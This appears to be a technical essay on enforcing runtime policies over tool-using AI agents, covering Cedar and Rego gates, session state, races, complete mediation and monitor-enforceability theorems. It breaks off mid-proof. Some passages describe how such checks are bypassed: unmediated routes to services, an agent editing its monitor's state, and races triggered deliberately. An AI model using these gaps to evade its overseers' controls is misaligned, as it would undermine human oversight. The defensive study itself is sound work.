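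An agent can write its own limits, but the server has to approve them, and it can be hard to tell what the server has approved. Alongside the Rego text, the agent can declare a plain list of actions and locations, which the server compares with what the agent may do. The list can include `pay`, but any amounts appear only in the Rego text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can permit more than it seems to, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether one Rego policy allows only what another does. They suggest a light automatic inspection and leave final responsibility with the service.

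Cedar would suit this step better because its solver can compare a proposed policy with the company's own limits for every request that fits the schema. The draft allows other languages but defines only Rego. It also includes a warning about recursive rules, although Open Policy Agent rejects them.

The proposal has no official standing so far. It is an individual submission dated 9 June 2026, and no IETF working group has adopted it. No revision had appeared by early December, and the draft expires on 11 December 2026 unless its authors renew it. A companion draft from July, *AI Agent Authorization* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), builds on it and expires on 7 January 2027.

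### From a decision to a payment

Suppose a manager approves a $400 payment to Marlow Print. The assistant then reads a corrected invoice and changes the account number before it pays. The policy requires a manager's approval, and one exists, but the manager approved a payment to the original account.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this gap between a decision and its execution. Its scheme judges a single action, with every detail filled in, against two policies. The first sets the company's basic limits, and the second can add conditions without weakening them. Each required piece of evidence, such as an approval, must count as valid. If it is missing, expired, contradictory or of unknown status, the payment does not go ahead.

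Approving an action produces a record tied to that exact action. The record can support an execution grant, a single-use permission that expires. The payment service checks the grant again when the assistant uses it, so changing the account number requires a new decision.

Wu and colleagues built a small version for financial transfers. It gave the specified results in all 34 fixed test cases and all 15 checks on changes and expiry. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant produced exactly one payment. This version kept the grants in one program's memory and simulated the payments, so the tests show that the design can run but provide little evidence of how well it would work in a bank.

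The scheme needs no new policy language. Wu and colleagues write that a company could compile its two policies to Cedar or Rego, or express them in XACML. Cedar can easily test whether the approved account number equals the one in the request. But how the company connects the parts determines whether the payment service refuses to move money without a grant and whether it pays the account named in the grant.

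### Complete mediation

In security engineering, complete mediation is the requirement that every action capable of causing a protected effect passes through the check. A proof about a Cedar policy covers only the requests that reach the decision point. If the assistant can also connect directly to the payment service, the proof does not cover payments made that way. Wu and colleagues therefore treat complete mediation as a property of the deployment that neither a policy nor a decision can establish. AWS similarly limits its promise of enforcement to "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway".

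The description of the action also has to be accurate. If a policy limits payments to $500 but the payment tool interprets `amount` in the invoice's currency, a call with `amount = 480` for a euro invoice passes even when the payment is worth more than $500. Interception and evaluation both worked, but the policy's author wrongly assumed the amount would be in dollars.

A company can close off other routes by keeping the payment service's password or key away from the agent. Strands Box, an open-source program that AWS released in October 2026, does this for configured services. The agent has only a placeholder, which a gateway replaces with the real key when a request goes out. The agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. Strands Box checks all of the agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic against a Dogwood policy.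 In Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), the AWS engineer Marc Brooker says the sandbox should ensure that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box".

The guarantee doesn't cover files that the company grants to the agent directly. The operating system limits access to those files, but reads and writes to them never reach the policy. Brooker also concedes that the checkpoints contain complex code, and that a bug in it could let actions bypass the policy. The October release was a developer preview that ran only on recent Macs.

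### One call, many effects

The payment tool takes a recipient and an amount and makes one payment. Its arguments describe nearly everything the company cares about, so one rule can cover every call.

Many agents also have a tool that runs code, such as Codex's `shell`. A single call can read a hundred files, delete some of them and contact several outside services, but the policy receives it as one action with a long string as its argument. Cedar can match simple patterns in that string, and Rego can match more elaborate ones. However, countless programs can have the same effect, and what a program does may depend on data it reads while running. A policy at this level can sensibly forbid the tool or restrict who may use it, but it can't enforce a limit on payments the script makes.

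The alternative is to check the code's operations as it runs. Trusted Remote Execution, or Rex, which AWS released as open source in May 2026, runs scripts in a small language that has no direct access to the computer. When a script tries to open a file, contact a server or stop a process, Rex first checks the operation against a Cedar policy. A refused operation returns an error to the script and never reaches the operating system, according to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026). The policy can therefore let an agent read logs but not delete them, whatever script the agent writes.

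Operations at this level are easy to intercept but carry less information about the business. A rule about confidential folders needs only to know which file is being opened, but a $500 limit can't be enforced from a request to connect to a server, because the amount is somewhere in the data being sent. The network gateway in Strands Box handles requests to known services in more detail, and Brooker gives the example of a cap on what an agent spends through a payments service. Someone has to configure the gateway to find the amount in the request, which takes much the same work as building a payment tool.

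Checks on single operations can also stop a script partway through, whereas a check on the whole script either allows or blocks all of it. If a script makes five payments and the policy forbids the fourth, which is for $600, a check on each payment stops the fourth after the first three suppliers have been paid.

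## Can a rule that sees one request constrain a sequence of actions?

Suppose the assistant tries to email a café to order sandwiches. Constraint 3 allows this in most sessions but forbids it once the assistant has read a confidential file. The request has the same user, tool, address and text in both cases. A policy that receives only these facts must give the same answer both times, so it will either block a harmless order or allow an email the company has ruled out.

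Some researchers conclude that ordinary access control cannot govern agents. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company: "No inspection of either step alone reveals the violation." They define a policy as a function of the agent's identity, its steps so far, the action it proposes and a record shared by all the company's agents. Under this definition, access control is the special case that ignores the steps so far and the shared record, so it can stop an agent from ever sending email but can't block email only after the agent has read certain data.

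An experiment in *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) illustrates the objection. The protocol's gate gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and raises the score when an agent repeats itself. It approves requests that score up to 39, refers those from 40 to 69 to a person and refuses anything higher. Fernandez sent it 500 requests to transfer money, each with a base score of 35. A version without memory approved all 500, while the full version approved two.

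The first number follows from the arithmetic, since a scorer without memory returns 35 every time. The second does not show that the gate made good decisions, because each transfer was valid on its own and a company with many invoices to pay would want more than two transfers to go through.

### What the attributes have to distinguish

The objection is correct about some sets of attributes and wrong about others, and a short argument gives the exact limit. Let *s* be a complete situation: everything the agent has done so far, the state of the world and the action it now proposes. Let α(*s*) be the attributes that the gate passes to the policy, and let C(*s*) be the right answer under the constraint, either permit or deny. A policy P expresses the constraint if P(α(*s*)) = C(*s*) in every situation. Such a policy exists exactly when

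α(*s*) = α(*t*) implies C(*s*) = C(*t*), for all situations *s* and *t*.

To prove this, suppose first that P is always right and that *s* and *t* have the same attributes. Then C(*s*) = P(α(*s*)) = P(α(*t*)) = C(*t*). Conversely, suppose that situations with the same attributes always need the same answer. For each combination of attributes *x* that can occur, pick any situation *s* with those attributes and let P(*x*) = C(*s*). Every choice of *s* gives the same P(*x*), so P is well defined and always right.

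Margheri and colleagues proved the first half for their own XACML-like language, showing that two requests receive the same decision if they agree on every attribute that a policy names. The second half guarantees only that a suitable function exists, which may not help much in practice. If the attributes include the full text of an email, some function picks out exactly the emails that contain personal data, but nobody knows how to write it in Cedar.

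The condition applies only to policies that block everything they should and allow everything else. A company willing to block too much can enforce constraint 3 without a record of earlier actions, by refusing all outside email or all access to confidential files.

Security researchers knew about this limit before anyone applied it to agents. Margheri, Pugliese and Tiezzi (2015), in *On Properties of Policy-Based Specifications*, discuss a bank where the clerk who submits a loan request must not also approve it. A policy can detect the conflict from a single access request if the clerk holds both roles at once, but not if the clerk submits the loan request in one role and returns later in the other to approve it. The researchers address this by storing the clerk's earlier actions in attributes.

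### Remembering one fact about the session

The same remedy works for agents. Once the gate supplies an attribute recording whether the session has read a confidential file, the two café orders have different attributes.

The general method uses an automaton, which is a set of states with a rule for moving between them. If the current state is *q* and the agent carries out action *a*, the new state is d(*q*, *a*). Some states are bad, meaning the agent has broken the constraint. When the agent proposes *a*, the gate computes d(*q*, *a*). If that state is bad, the gate denies the action and leaves *q* unchanged. Otherwise it permits the action and, once the agent has carried it out, sets *q* to d(*q*, *a*).

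A run under this gate never reaches a bad state, because the starting state is not bad and the gate permits an action only if it leads to another state that is not bad. The gate also blocks nothing it could safely allow, because it denies an action only when that action would itself break the constraint. The method works only for constraints that have a bad state to avoid. Constraint 4 has none, because it sets no deadline and a missing notice could always arrive later.

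Constraint 3 needs two states besides the bad one. A session starts out clean and becomes exposed when the assistant reads a confidential file.

| Current state | Reads a confidential file | Emails someone outside | Does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | exposed | clean | clean |
| exposed | exposed | bad | exposed |

In a clean session the café order goes through. After the assistant has read the merger plan, the same order would lead to the bad state, so the gate refuses it, though an email to a colleague is still fine. The gate has to remember only one yes-or-no value, and the Cedar policy is short:

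```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"email", resource)
when { context.outside }
unless { context has exposed && !context.exposed };
```

If the program fails to supply `exposed`, this version blocks outside email instead of letting it through.

The program must set `exposed` before the file's text enters the model's prompt, because the model could propose an email in its next call. If the read fails halfway, the program should probably leave `exposed` set. That may block a few harmless emails, but clearing it could let a forbidden one out.

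When several agents share the work, the record also has to carry over from one agent to another. If the assistant asks a second agent to summarise the merger plan, the assistant's own trace contains no confidential read. Kaptein and colleagues say that at least the highest sensitivity level the second agent encountered should pass back to the first, and they leave open what else should. They also describe a bank that keeps an advisory agent and a trading agent apart. A breach of that separation may appear only in the agents' combined record, so a separate record for each is not enough.

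### Keeping a running total

For constraint 2, the state is the amount that the assistant has paid each recipient that day. A payment of *x* to a recipient whose total is *q* leads to the total *q* + *x*, or to the bad state if *q* + *x* is above 1,000. Suppose the assistant proposes four payments to Marlow Print:

| Proposed payment | Total so far | Total if paid | Decision | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
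| $400 | $0 | $400 | permit | $400 |
| $400 | $400 | $800 | permit | $800 |
| $300 | $800 | $1,100 | deny | $800 |
| $200 | $800 | $1,000 | permit | $1,000 |

The $300 payment was refused, so the total stays at $800 and the $200 payment is still within the limit. A program that also counted refused payments would have reached $1,100 and blocked the $200 payment.

With whole-dollar amounts, each recipient has 1,001 acceptable totals. Nobody would draw that automaton, but one addition and one comparison do the same job:

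```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { context has paidToday &&
         context.paidToday + context.amount <= 1000 };
```

(This assumes the schema requires an amount for every payment.) Unlike `exposed`, the total has to persist across sessions, and the program has to reset it at midnight.

### How much of the rule is in the policy

The Cedar policy for constraint 2 contains the $1,000 figure and an addition. The program that supplies `paidToday`, not the policy, limits the total to one day, leaves out refused payments, and counts two bank accounts belonging to Marlow Print as one recipient.

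The company can put more of the rule into the policy if it uses Rego. The program then passes along a log of payments, and the policy works out the total:

```rego
paid_today := sum([p.amount |
    some p in input.payments
    p.recipient == input.recipient
    p.day == input.day
])
```

Now the program only has to add each completed payment to the log, and an auditor can read nearly the whole constraint in one place. Cedar must be given the total, as it was for the batch of payments.

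The company could also have the program decide whether a payment breaks the limit and pass the answer as `context.breaksLimit`, leaving the policy to forbid any payment for which this is true. If this counts as expressing the limit in Cedar, then Cedar can express every constraint that a program can check, so the claim means little. It is more useful to ask which parts of the constraint someone can read and verify in the policy. Cedar's solver can prove that no permitted payment takes `paidToday` above $1,000, but it cannot prove that `paidToday` is the amount paid today. Mondl and colleagues' medical policies had this weakness wherever they relied on facts about the session.

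Passing the whole history also takes more work as a run gets longer. Kaptein and colleagues have seen agents take thousands of steps on one task, and they recommend keeping a few values for each task instead, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has given approval and the number of steps. Updating these values takes the same short time however long the run has been.

The condition on attributes also shows how far a company can compress the history. Two histories can share a state only if the gate should treat every possible continuation the same way after both. Payments of $400 and then $300 can share a state with $300 and then $400, but not with a single payment of $400, because a further $500 is acceptable only after the single payment. Later rules may also need information that the current summary leaves out. If the company later limits the number of payments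 per day, the stored total won't help, so it is worth keeping the full log even if the gate does not use it.

### Two payments at once

Suppose the assistant has paid Marlow Print $400 today, and two sessions each propose another $400 at almost the same moment.

| Step | Session A | Session B | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the total, $400 | | $400 |
| 2 | | reads the total, $400 | $400 |
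| 3 | gets "permit", since $800 is within the limit | | $400 |
| 4 | | gets "permit" for the same reason | $400 |
| 5 | pays and records $800 | | $800 |
| 6 | | pays and records $800 | $800 |

Marlow Print has received $1,200, but the record shows only $800, so the gate would permit a further $200. Both decisions were correct for the attributes the policy received. The induction proof fails because it assumed *q* was still the current state when the action happened. To keep the guarantee, the gate has to read the state, decide, act and update the state as if in one indivisible step.

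*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that a gate that decides in one step and acts in another cannot always enforce its rule. The proof assumes that outside events can make an acceptable action unacceptable, and that nothing stops such an event from occurring between the decision and the action. It constructs a run in which the gate approves an action, the event happens, and the system then carries out the action in a state where the rule forbids it. This run is impossible in a system that decides and acts in one step.

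The theorem's conclusion follows largely from its assumptions, so it is not surprising. The discussion of repairs that fail is more practical. A more elaborate policy does not help, because the existing policy was already correct for the state it received. Storing the total in a fast shared database or checking again just before paying narrows the gap between the check and the payment, but neither closes it.

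Fernandez classifies Open Policy Agent and Cedar as "split" systems, which cannot give the guarantee. This classification reflects how companies usually deploy them, not a limit of the languages. According to the paper, a lock or database transaction that covers both the policy check and the action satisfies the definition. The Agent Control Protocol, which Fernandez classifies as indivisible, depends on a similar mechanism. It assumes a ledger that processes requests as if they came one at a time. With weaker storage, according to its specification, two evaluations can read the same old state.

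A test in *Agent Control Protocol* itself supports this reading. Fernandez sent ten transfer requests from one agent to a Rego policy without memory, which allowed all ten. When the calling program added a `request_count` attribute, the policy refused requests once the count reached the threshold. Fernandez attributes the remaining difficulty to the surrounding system, which has to keep the count accurate, rather than to the policy's syntax.

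For the daily limit, the program could lock Marlow Print's total, have Cedar evaluate the request, add the $400 if Cedar allows it, and then release the lock. Alternatively, a single database command can add the $400 only if the total stays within $1,000, but then the database enforces the limit instead of Cedar.

The payment happens at a bank, which will not take part in the company's transaction. The usual solution is to reserve the money first. The program adds the $400 to the total when it permits the payment and subtracts it only if the payment definitely fails. If the connection drops and the outcome is unclear, the reservation stays until someone checks. The recorded total may then be temporarily too high, which can block an acceptable payment, but it is never too low. This works because only the company's own payments change the total. Reservation does not work for facts that other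 people control, such as whether a court has frozen the supplier's account.

Human approval can reopen the gap between the check and the action. Suppose the gate refers a $400 payment to a manager at nine, when Marlow Print's total is $400. By the time she approves it at three, the total is $800, so the program must check the limit again when it acts on her approval. Fernandez proves that referring a decision to a person keeps the guarantee only if the final check and the action happen as one indivisible step.

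Kaptein and colleagues are less strict about simultaneous requests. In the product they describe, copies of the shared record may briefly disagree, and they accept that the gate "may miss violations in high-concurrency edge cases". That may be tolerable for a step counter, but it is a poor choice for payments, because someone who has gained influence over the assistant could deliberately trigger many at once to cause such a miss. Decat, Lagaisse and Joosen developed a stricter method for large systems, which uses the structure of policy evaluation to control concurrency. It prevents incorrect decisions across many machines and adds only a limited, bounded delay.

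### Access control with a memory

Engineers built access control that considers past actions long before language models existed. One reason was a flaw in stack inspection, which decides what a program may do from the pieces of code that are currently running. *History-Based Access Control with Local Policies* (2005) explains that once an untrusted piece of code has finished, it no longer affects the check, even if trusted code goes on to use its result. The same problem arises when an agent has finished reading a file but the text is still in its prompt. History-based access control fixes this by basing the decision on what has already happened in the run. In *A Scalable History-based Policy Engine*, Gama, Ribeiro and Ferreira applied the idea to business rules, such as one that stops an employee from both issuing a voucher and approving its payment.

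Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu went further with their usage control model, set out in full in 2004. In this model, using a resource can change the attributes of the user or the resource, and the policy specifies how. For example, a customer may play a film if their prepaid credit covers the price, which the policy then subtracts. Updates can happen before, during or after use. The system can also keep checking during use and withdraw access if an attribute changes.

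Constraint 2 fits this model well. `paidToday` is a changeable attribute, and reserving the money is an update before use. An auditor would find both the comparison with $1,000 and the instruction to add the payment in the policy. Rego and Cedar policies return a decision and leave any update to the surrounding program. XACML comes somewhat closer, because a policy can require the enforcement point to make the update as part of a "permit" decision. Some newer languages for agents have built-in support for history.

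Even when the policy includes the update, two simultaneous requests can both read the same old total. Martinelli, Matteucci and colleagues treat history, usage control and simultaneous access as parts of one problem in *Concurrent History-based Usage Control Policies*.

### Adding facts before Cedar decides

Amazon's gateway can supply stored facts to Cedar through interceptors, which AWS's *Implement custom authentication for tools integration using request Lambda interceptor* describes as "custom code that runs each time an agent calls a tool". A request interceptor runs before Cedar evaluates the call, so it can look up a fact and add it to the request.

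HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* (2026) reproduces an AWS walkthrough of this pattern. An insurance company wants users in the European Union to see summaries but not individual claims. Cedar cannot look up a user's location, so the interceptor looks it up and adds it to the tool's arguments as `geography`. A Cedar policy then blocks EU users from the tools that return individual claims. The interceptor overwrites any `geography` value already there, which is essential because the model fills in the other arguments and could write this one too. If a user is missing from the lookup list, the interceptor adds `UNKNOWN`, so a policy that blocks only `EU` would let that user through.

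The walkthrough recommends interceptors for anything that requires a lookup or depends on state, such as a limit on how often each user may call a tool. It recommends Cedar for any rule that is a logical condition on the resulting facts. Moving part of a rule into an interceptor creates more work for engineers, who have to write the logging themselves and redeploy the code after every change. With Cedar, the gateway can log every decision automatically, and a new policy takes effect through a simple request to the service.

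A user's location changes rarely, so this example avoids the difficulties of a running total. For constraint 2, a request interceptor could read `paidToday`, Cedar could decide whether to allow the payment, the payment tool could make it, and a response interceptor, which runs after the tool, could record the new total. Without a lock around all four steps, two $400 payments can both get through, as in the table above. The request interceptor could reserve the money instead, but it runs before Cedar, so the company would also need to release the reservation whenever Cedar refused the payment. It may be simplest for Cedar to make a first check and for the payment service to enforce the limit on the total.

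### Checks against an airline's database

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured what simple checks on arguments and stored state can achieve. They used the airline section of τ²-bench, a test suite in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The agent has a written rulebook, but the tools carry out any well-formed call, so a ticket cancellation that the rules forbid goes through without an error message. In 78 percent of the failures they observed with OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported a problem.

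They added four gates, each a short Python function that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows or rejects the call. Three enforce rules on cancellations, baggage and the number of passengers, and the fourth stops the agent from changing a record it has not read in the session. Each rejection includes a reason, which the agent can use to try something else. Although the gates are written in Python, Rego or Cedar could check most of the same conditions if a program supplied the booking's details as attributes.

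With 50 tasks and five attempts at each, the gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. When the test was repeated with 15 new attempts per task, the rate rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The share of tasks that the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 percent. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. The success rate of gpt-5.2, a stronger but now superseded model, rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. Reddy and colleagues treat that result as suggestive because they did not repeat it and the uncertainty is large.

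The gates made the clearest difference when a customer lied to get a cancellation. In 16 attempts at one such task, across several model settings, the agent with gates succeeded every time, while agents without them succeeded at most once. The gate took the facts from the database, so the customer's story could not affect its decision.

The gates did not help where the tools already refused forbidden calls. In the test suite's retail section, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent. The drop could be chance, though a mistake in one gate seems to explain much of it. In the airline tests, most of the improvement came from the cancellation gate. All 161 of its rejections were correct, while 40 of the baggage gate's 42 rejections blocked changes that the agent should have made. The researchers wrote the gates from the same rulebook that the tasks test, so a new set of tasks might show a smaller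 improvement.

These results are better evidence for checks on the present state than for checks on what the agent did earlier. The database preserves some history, including which flights a customer has already taken, and a gate can read this without its own memory. Only the rule that the agent must read a record before changing it needs a log of the session. The gate enforcing that rule was correct in 70 of its 90 rejections, and when Reddy and colleagues removed it from a larger set of five gates, the success rate rose slightly.

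## Which constraints can any check before an action enforce?

A check that runs before each action can enforce any constraint that amounts to avoiding a bad state, provided it stores the information it needs. Researchers proved long before AI agents existed that such a check can enforce little else. Their results depend only on what the check can observe, store and do, so they apply to checks written in Cedar, Rego, Python or any other language.

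Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proves that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a single run and its only power is to stop that run. Later researchers gave the monitor more or fewer powers, which changed the set of properties it could enforce.

### Good and bad prefixes

A prefix of a trace is the part of it up to some point. For a given constraint, a prefix is bad if every continuation breaks the constraint, and good if at least one continuation complies. Under constraint 3, "read the merger plan, email the café" is a bad prefix, because nothing the assistant does afterwards can undo the email. Under constraint 2, two payments of $400 to Marlow Print form a good prefix.

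A constraint is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. In symbols, let *P* be the set of traces that comply, and let *x*[..*n*] be the first *n* actions of *x*. Then *P* is a safety property if

*x* ∉ *P* implies that, for some *n*, no continuation of *x*[..*n*] is in *P*.

The violation therefore happens at a definite step. A liveness property has no bad prefixes at all, so compliance is still possible whatever has happened so far. Constraint 4 is a liveness property, because the assistant can always send the missing notices later. (The theory allows traces that never end, since some programs have no planned end. A trace in which the notice never comes does break the constraint.)

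Many rules combine safety and liveness properties. If an assistant must answer every customer and never promise a refund, answering every customer is a liveness property and never promising a refund is a safety property. Bowen Alpern and Schneider showed in the 1980s that every constraint on single traces can be split this way.

### Why stopping a run enforces only safety

Schneider's monitor can either let the program take its next step or permanently stop the program. It has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different inputs.

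A monitor that checks each action before it runs must judge each trace on its own, because it has access only to the current one. It must also stop the run at any action that would leave the trace in breach, even if a later action could restore compliance, because the program might halt before taking that later action. Rejecting a prefix therefore rejects every continuation of it. If a trace breaks the constraint, the monitor must reject it after a finite number of actions, because it can only intervene at a finite point in the run.

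If any trace breaks the constraint, the monitor rejects some prefix of it and every continuation of that prefix. Every violating trace therefore has a bad prefix, so the constraint is a safety property.

Schneider illustrates the limit with online sales. After a customer pays, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service. It cannot guarantee that the seller provides it, because the seller can stop acting.

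Blocking more than necessary never breaks a safety property, so a company can replace a constraint that is hard to check with a stricter one, though the stricter one will also block some acceptable actions. Several monitors in a row enforce all of their constraints, so the company can write constraints 1 to 3 as separate policies. Cedar combines separate `forbid` rules in the same way.

### Security automata

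Schneider calls the kind of automaton that tracked constraints 2 and 3 a security automaton. The paper's first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, which is nearly constraint 3. A security automaton has no bad state and no transitions for forbidden actions. The monitor ends the run when the program attempts a forbidden action.

Gates for agents usually refuse a forbidden call and let the agent continue. Schneider found that a monitor free to choose between stopping the run and refusing an action can enforce the same constraints as one that can only stop the run. A monitor that must always let the run continue can enforce fewer. Suppose a program must take a certain action within ten steps. A monitor can enforce this by ending the run after nine steps if the program hasn't taken the action, but not if it must let the program keep taking other steps.

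The automaton may have infinitely many states, since some safety properties depend on a sum that grows without limit. Schneider did not expect this to matter in practice, because real security policies need only modest storage. Two other assumptions are harder to meet for agents. The program must not be able to alter the monitor's state, so the record that a session is exposed must not be stored in a file the assistant can edit. The monitor must also recognise every action the constraint covers. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the definition of "send" must include them all.

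Whether a rule is exact can depend on this last assumption. *Tether* (2026) compares two versions of a policy in Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that AgentCore supports. The policy forbids uploading a file that the agent copied from any server on a list and has not rewritten since. When the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the policy can refer to those events directly. When it has only a shell, each event is a command string, so the policy is only approximate.

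### Monitors that hold back and insert actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker first made Schneider's limit exact in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). A monitor that can only accept an action or halt the program can enforce a property if and only if it is a safety property, it permits doing nothing, and an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace complies with it.

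They then gave the monitor two more powers. The resulting edit automaton can hold back an action while the program continues as if it had happened, and it can insert actions of its own. Suppose the company moves money between two internal budgets by writing a debit and a credit to a database, and no debit may stand without its credit. This rule is not a safety property, because a later credit can repair the breach left by a debit alone. The edit automaton holds the debit and writes both entries when the credit arrives. If the credit never arrives, the database does not change. Database transactions work in much the same way.

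The technique enforces what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite trace satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. The monitor releases all the actions it has held each time the trace so far complies, so it eventually releases every action in a compliant trace. If a trace doesn't comply, the monitor releases only the actions up to the last point where the trace complied.

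All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, such as a rule that any run that takes an action must eventually write an audit record. A rule that the program must close every resource it opens is not a renewal property. A program could open a second resource before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on forever. It would eventually close each one, but after the start at least one would always be open, so the monitor would wait forever.

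Holding an action back works only if the program can continue as though the action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an email while the program waits for the reply. Some actions also have a different effect if delayed, and the monitor may be unable to insert others because it lacks a secret key. These limits are severe for an agent, which reads the result of each call before it chooses the next. Edit automata are probably most useful for changes inside the company's own databases.

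### What a monitor has to compute

A monitor must also determine whether the next action would break the constraint. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares this task with inspecting a program before it runs.

A monitor can stop programs from writing to the part of a disk that starts the computer by checking each write just before it happens. Finding out in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever write there is as hard as the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. Checking at the time of the action helps with agents, because nobody can inspect a language model and list everything it will do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry, in which a procedure can confirm every violation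 of a safety rule by a program but not every case of compliance.

The monitor loses this advantage if a single action is itself a program. Suppose the assistant may run only scripts that never contact an outside server, and the gate receives each script as one call. The gate then faces the halting problem every time. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that if no algorithm can decide the exact rule, any gate on an agent that always reaches a decision and never admits a bad call must also refuse some acceptable ones. A gate that made neither mistake would itself be an algorithm for deciding the rule. Rex avoids this problem by checking each connection as the script runs.

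Hamlen and colleagues also corrected the earlier theory, which had counted some unenforceable constraints as enforceable. One reason a constraint can be unenforceable is that the monitor's own response may break it. For example, a monitor that can only end the run cannot enforce a rule that a program must save its work before it ends.

The other reason is that a monitor may detect a violation too late to prevent its effects. Suppose a service lends out a resource and cannot take it back. When a program reports that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. A program must not use the resource after making this report. A monitor can easily detect a forbidden use, but by then two programs have the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have to refuse the report whenever the program might use the resource again, and no algorithm can determine that in general.

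### Actions the gate can see but not prevent

Schneider had already noticed that no monitor can enforce some safety properties. For example, a policy may forbid a system from denying anyone a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time from passing. If the limit counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can stop the program before it exceeds the limit.

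Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this distinction into the theory. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. Two of their examples have similar wording but different results:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this, because it observes the failure and the ticks and then refuses any login that comes too soon.
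- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. A monitor cannot enforce this. After a request and three ticks the trace still complies, so the monitor has to accept it. If the fourth tick comes before the delivery, the rule is broken and the monitor could not have prevented it.

The monitor could avoid the second problem by refusing all requests, but it would then also refuse those that would have led to a prompt delivery.

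Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a constraint exactly when three conditions hold. Every trace that breaks the constraint must have a bad prefix that ends in a controllable action, an algorithm must be able to recognise the good prefixes, and doing nothing must be acceptable. An algorithm can also determine in advance whether a rule written as a finite automaton is enforceable, though it may be slow for large automata. In the delivery example, this algorithm would find a state in which the trace still complies but one more tick breaks the rule.

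Constraint 2 also depends on the clock, but midnight only resets the total, so time passing cannot break the constraint. The gate can refuse any payment that would break it.

Other people's actions, like the passing of time, can break a constraint without any action by the assistant. Suppose no outsider may have access to a confidential file. The assistant shares a folder of leaflets with Marlow Print, which the rule allows, and a colleague later saves the confidential merger plan in that folder. A gate on the assistant's tool calls might detect this but could not prevent it. The company would need a check in the file store, which could block the colleague's action.

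### Monitors that remember only what has occurred

In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) asked how much a monitor can enforce with less memory. Fong's monitor records which actions have occurred, but not their order or frequency.

Constraint 3 lets the assistant send an outside email before it reads a confidential file but not afterwards. The set is enough to enforce this, even though it doesn't record order. When the assistant proposes an outside email, everything in the set has already happened, so the gate only has to check whether the set contains a confidential read. Fong uses a rule of the same form, which forbids one action once another has occurred, as an example of what this monitor can enforce. The monitor can also enforce the Chinese Wall policy, which stops a consultant who has seen one client's files from opening those of a competitor.

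Constraint 2 is different. Suppose the assistant proposes to pay Marlow Print another $400:

| Payments so far today | What the monitor remembers | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| $400 once | {pay Marlow Print $400} | permit |
| $400 twice | {pay Marlow Print $400} | deny |

The monitor cannot tell the two cases apart, so it can enforce the daily limit only by refusing some acceptable payments.

Fong proves that discarding the order of actions also limits what a monitor can enforce. Suppose a policy allows only the sequences *abcd* and *badc*, along with their prefixes. The monitor stores the same set after *ab* as after *ba*. It has to allow *c* after *ab* and *d* after *ba*, so it also allows the forbidden sequence *abdc*.

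A monitor that keeps a set of past events can enforce more constraints if it can also delete events from the set. Suppose the assistant may edit a record only if it has read the record since anyone last changed it. A set that contains both "read" and "changed" doesn't show which came last. If each change deletes "read" from the set, the monitor can check whether "read" is there.

These limits also depend on how the company describes its actions. If each action includes its position in the sequence, no two actions are the same, and the set preserves the whole history. Fong notes that the monitor can then enforce everything that a security automaton could enforce on the original actions. Payments usually have a transaction number, so a set of numbered payments would be enough to enforce constraint 2 after all.

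### A theorem for agents that use tools

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to tool-using agents. Its main example is an assistant that sends email and makes payments. These actions cannot be undone, and they carry data such as amounts and addresses. The gate can allow each proposed action, block it or substitute another, and it may use outside facts to decide.

Ray requires a gate to be sound and transparent. The actions a sound gate lets through comply with the constraint, whatever the agent proposes. A transparent gate allows every action in a compliant sequence at once and unchanged. The theorem is that, for any constraint that at least one trace satisfies, a gate with both properties exists exactly when the constraint is a safety property and the gate can recognise the constraint's good prefixes from its stored state and the facts supplied.

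The stored state can include a position in a finite automaton, a fixed number of remembered values and a set of counters. For a daily limit like constraint 2, Ray uses a separate counter for each recipient on each day.

These conditions are sufficient because the automaton method from constraints 2 and 3 blocks exactly those actions that would create a bad prefix.

For the other direction, suppose a gate is sound and transparent but the constraint is not a safety property. Then some trace *x* breaks the constraint even though all its prefixes are good. For each step *t*, there is a compliant trace *z* that agrees with *x* up to and including step *t*. Let the agent propose the actions of *x* one by one:

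1. At step *t*, the gate has allowed the first *t* − 1 actions of *x* and must decide on the next.
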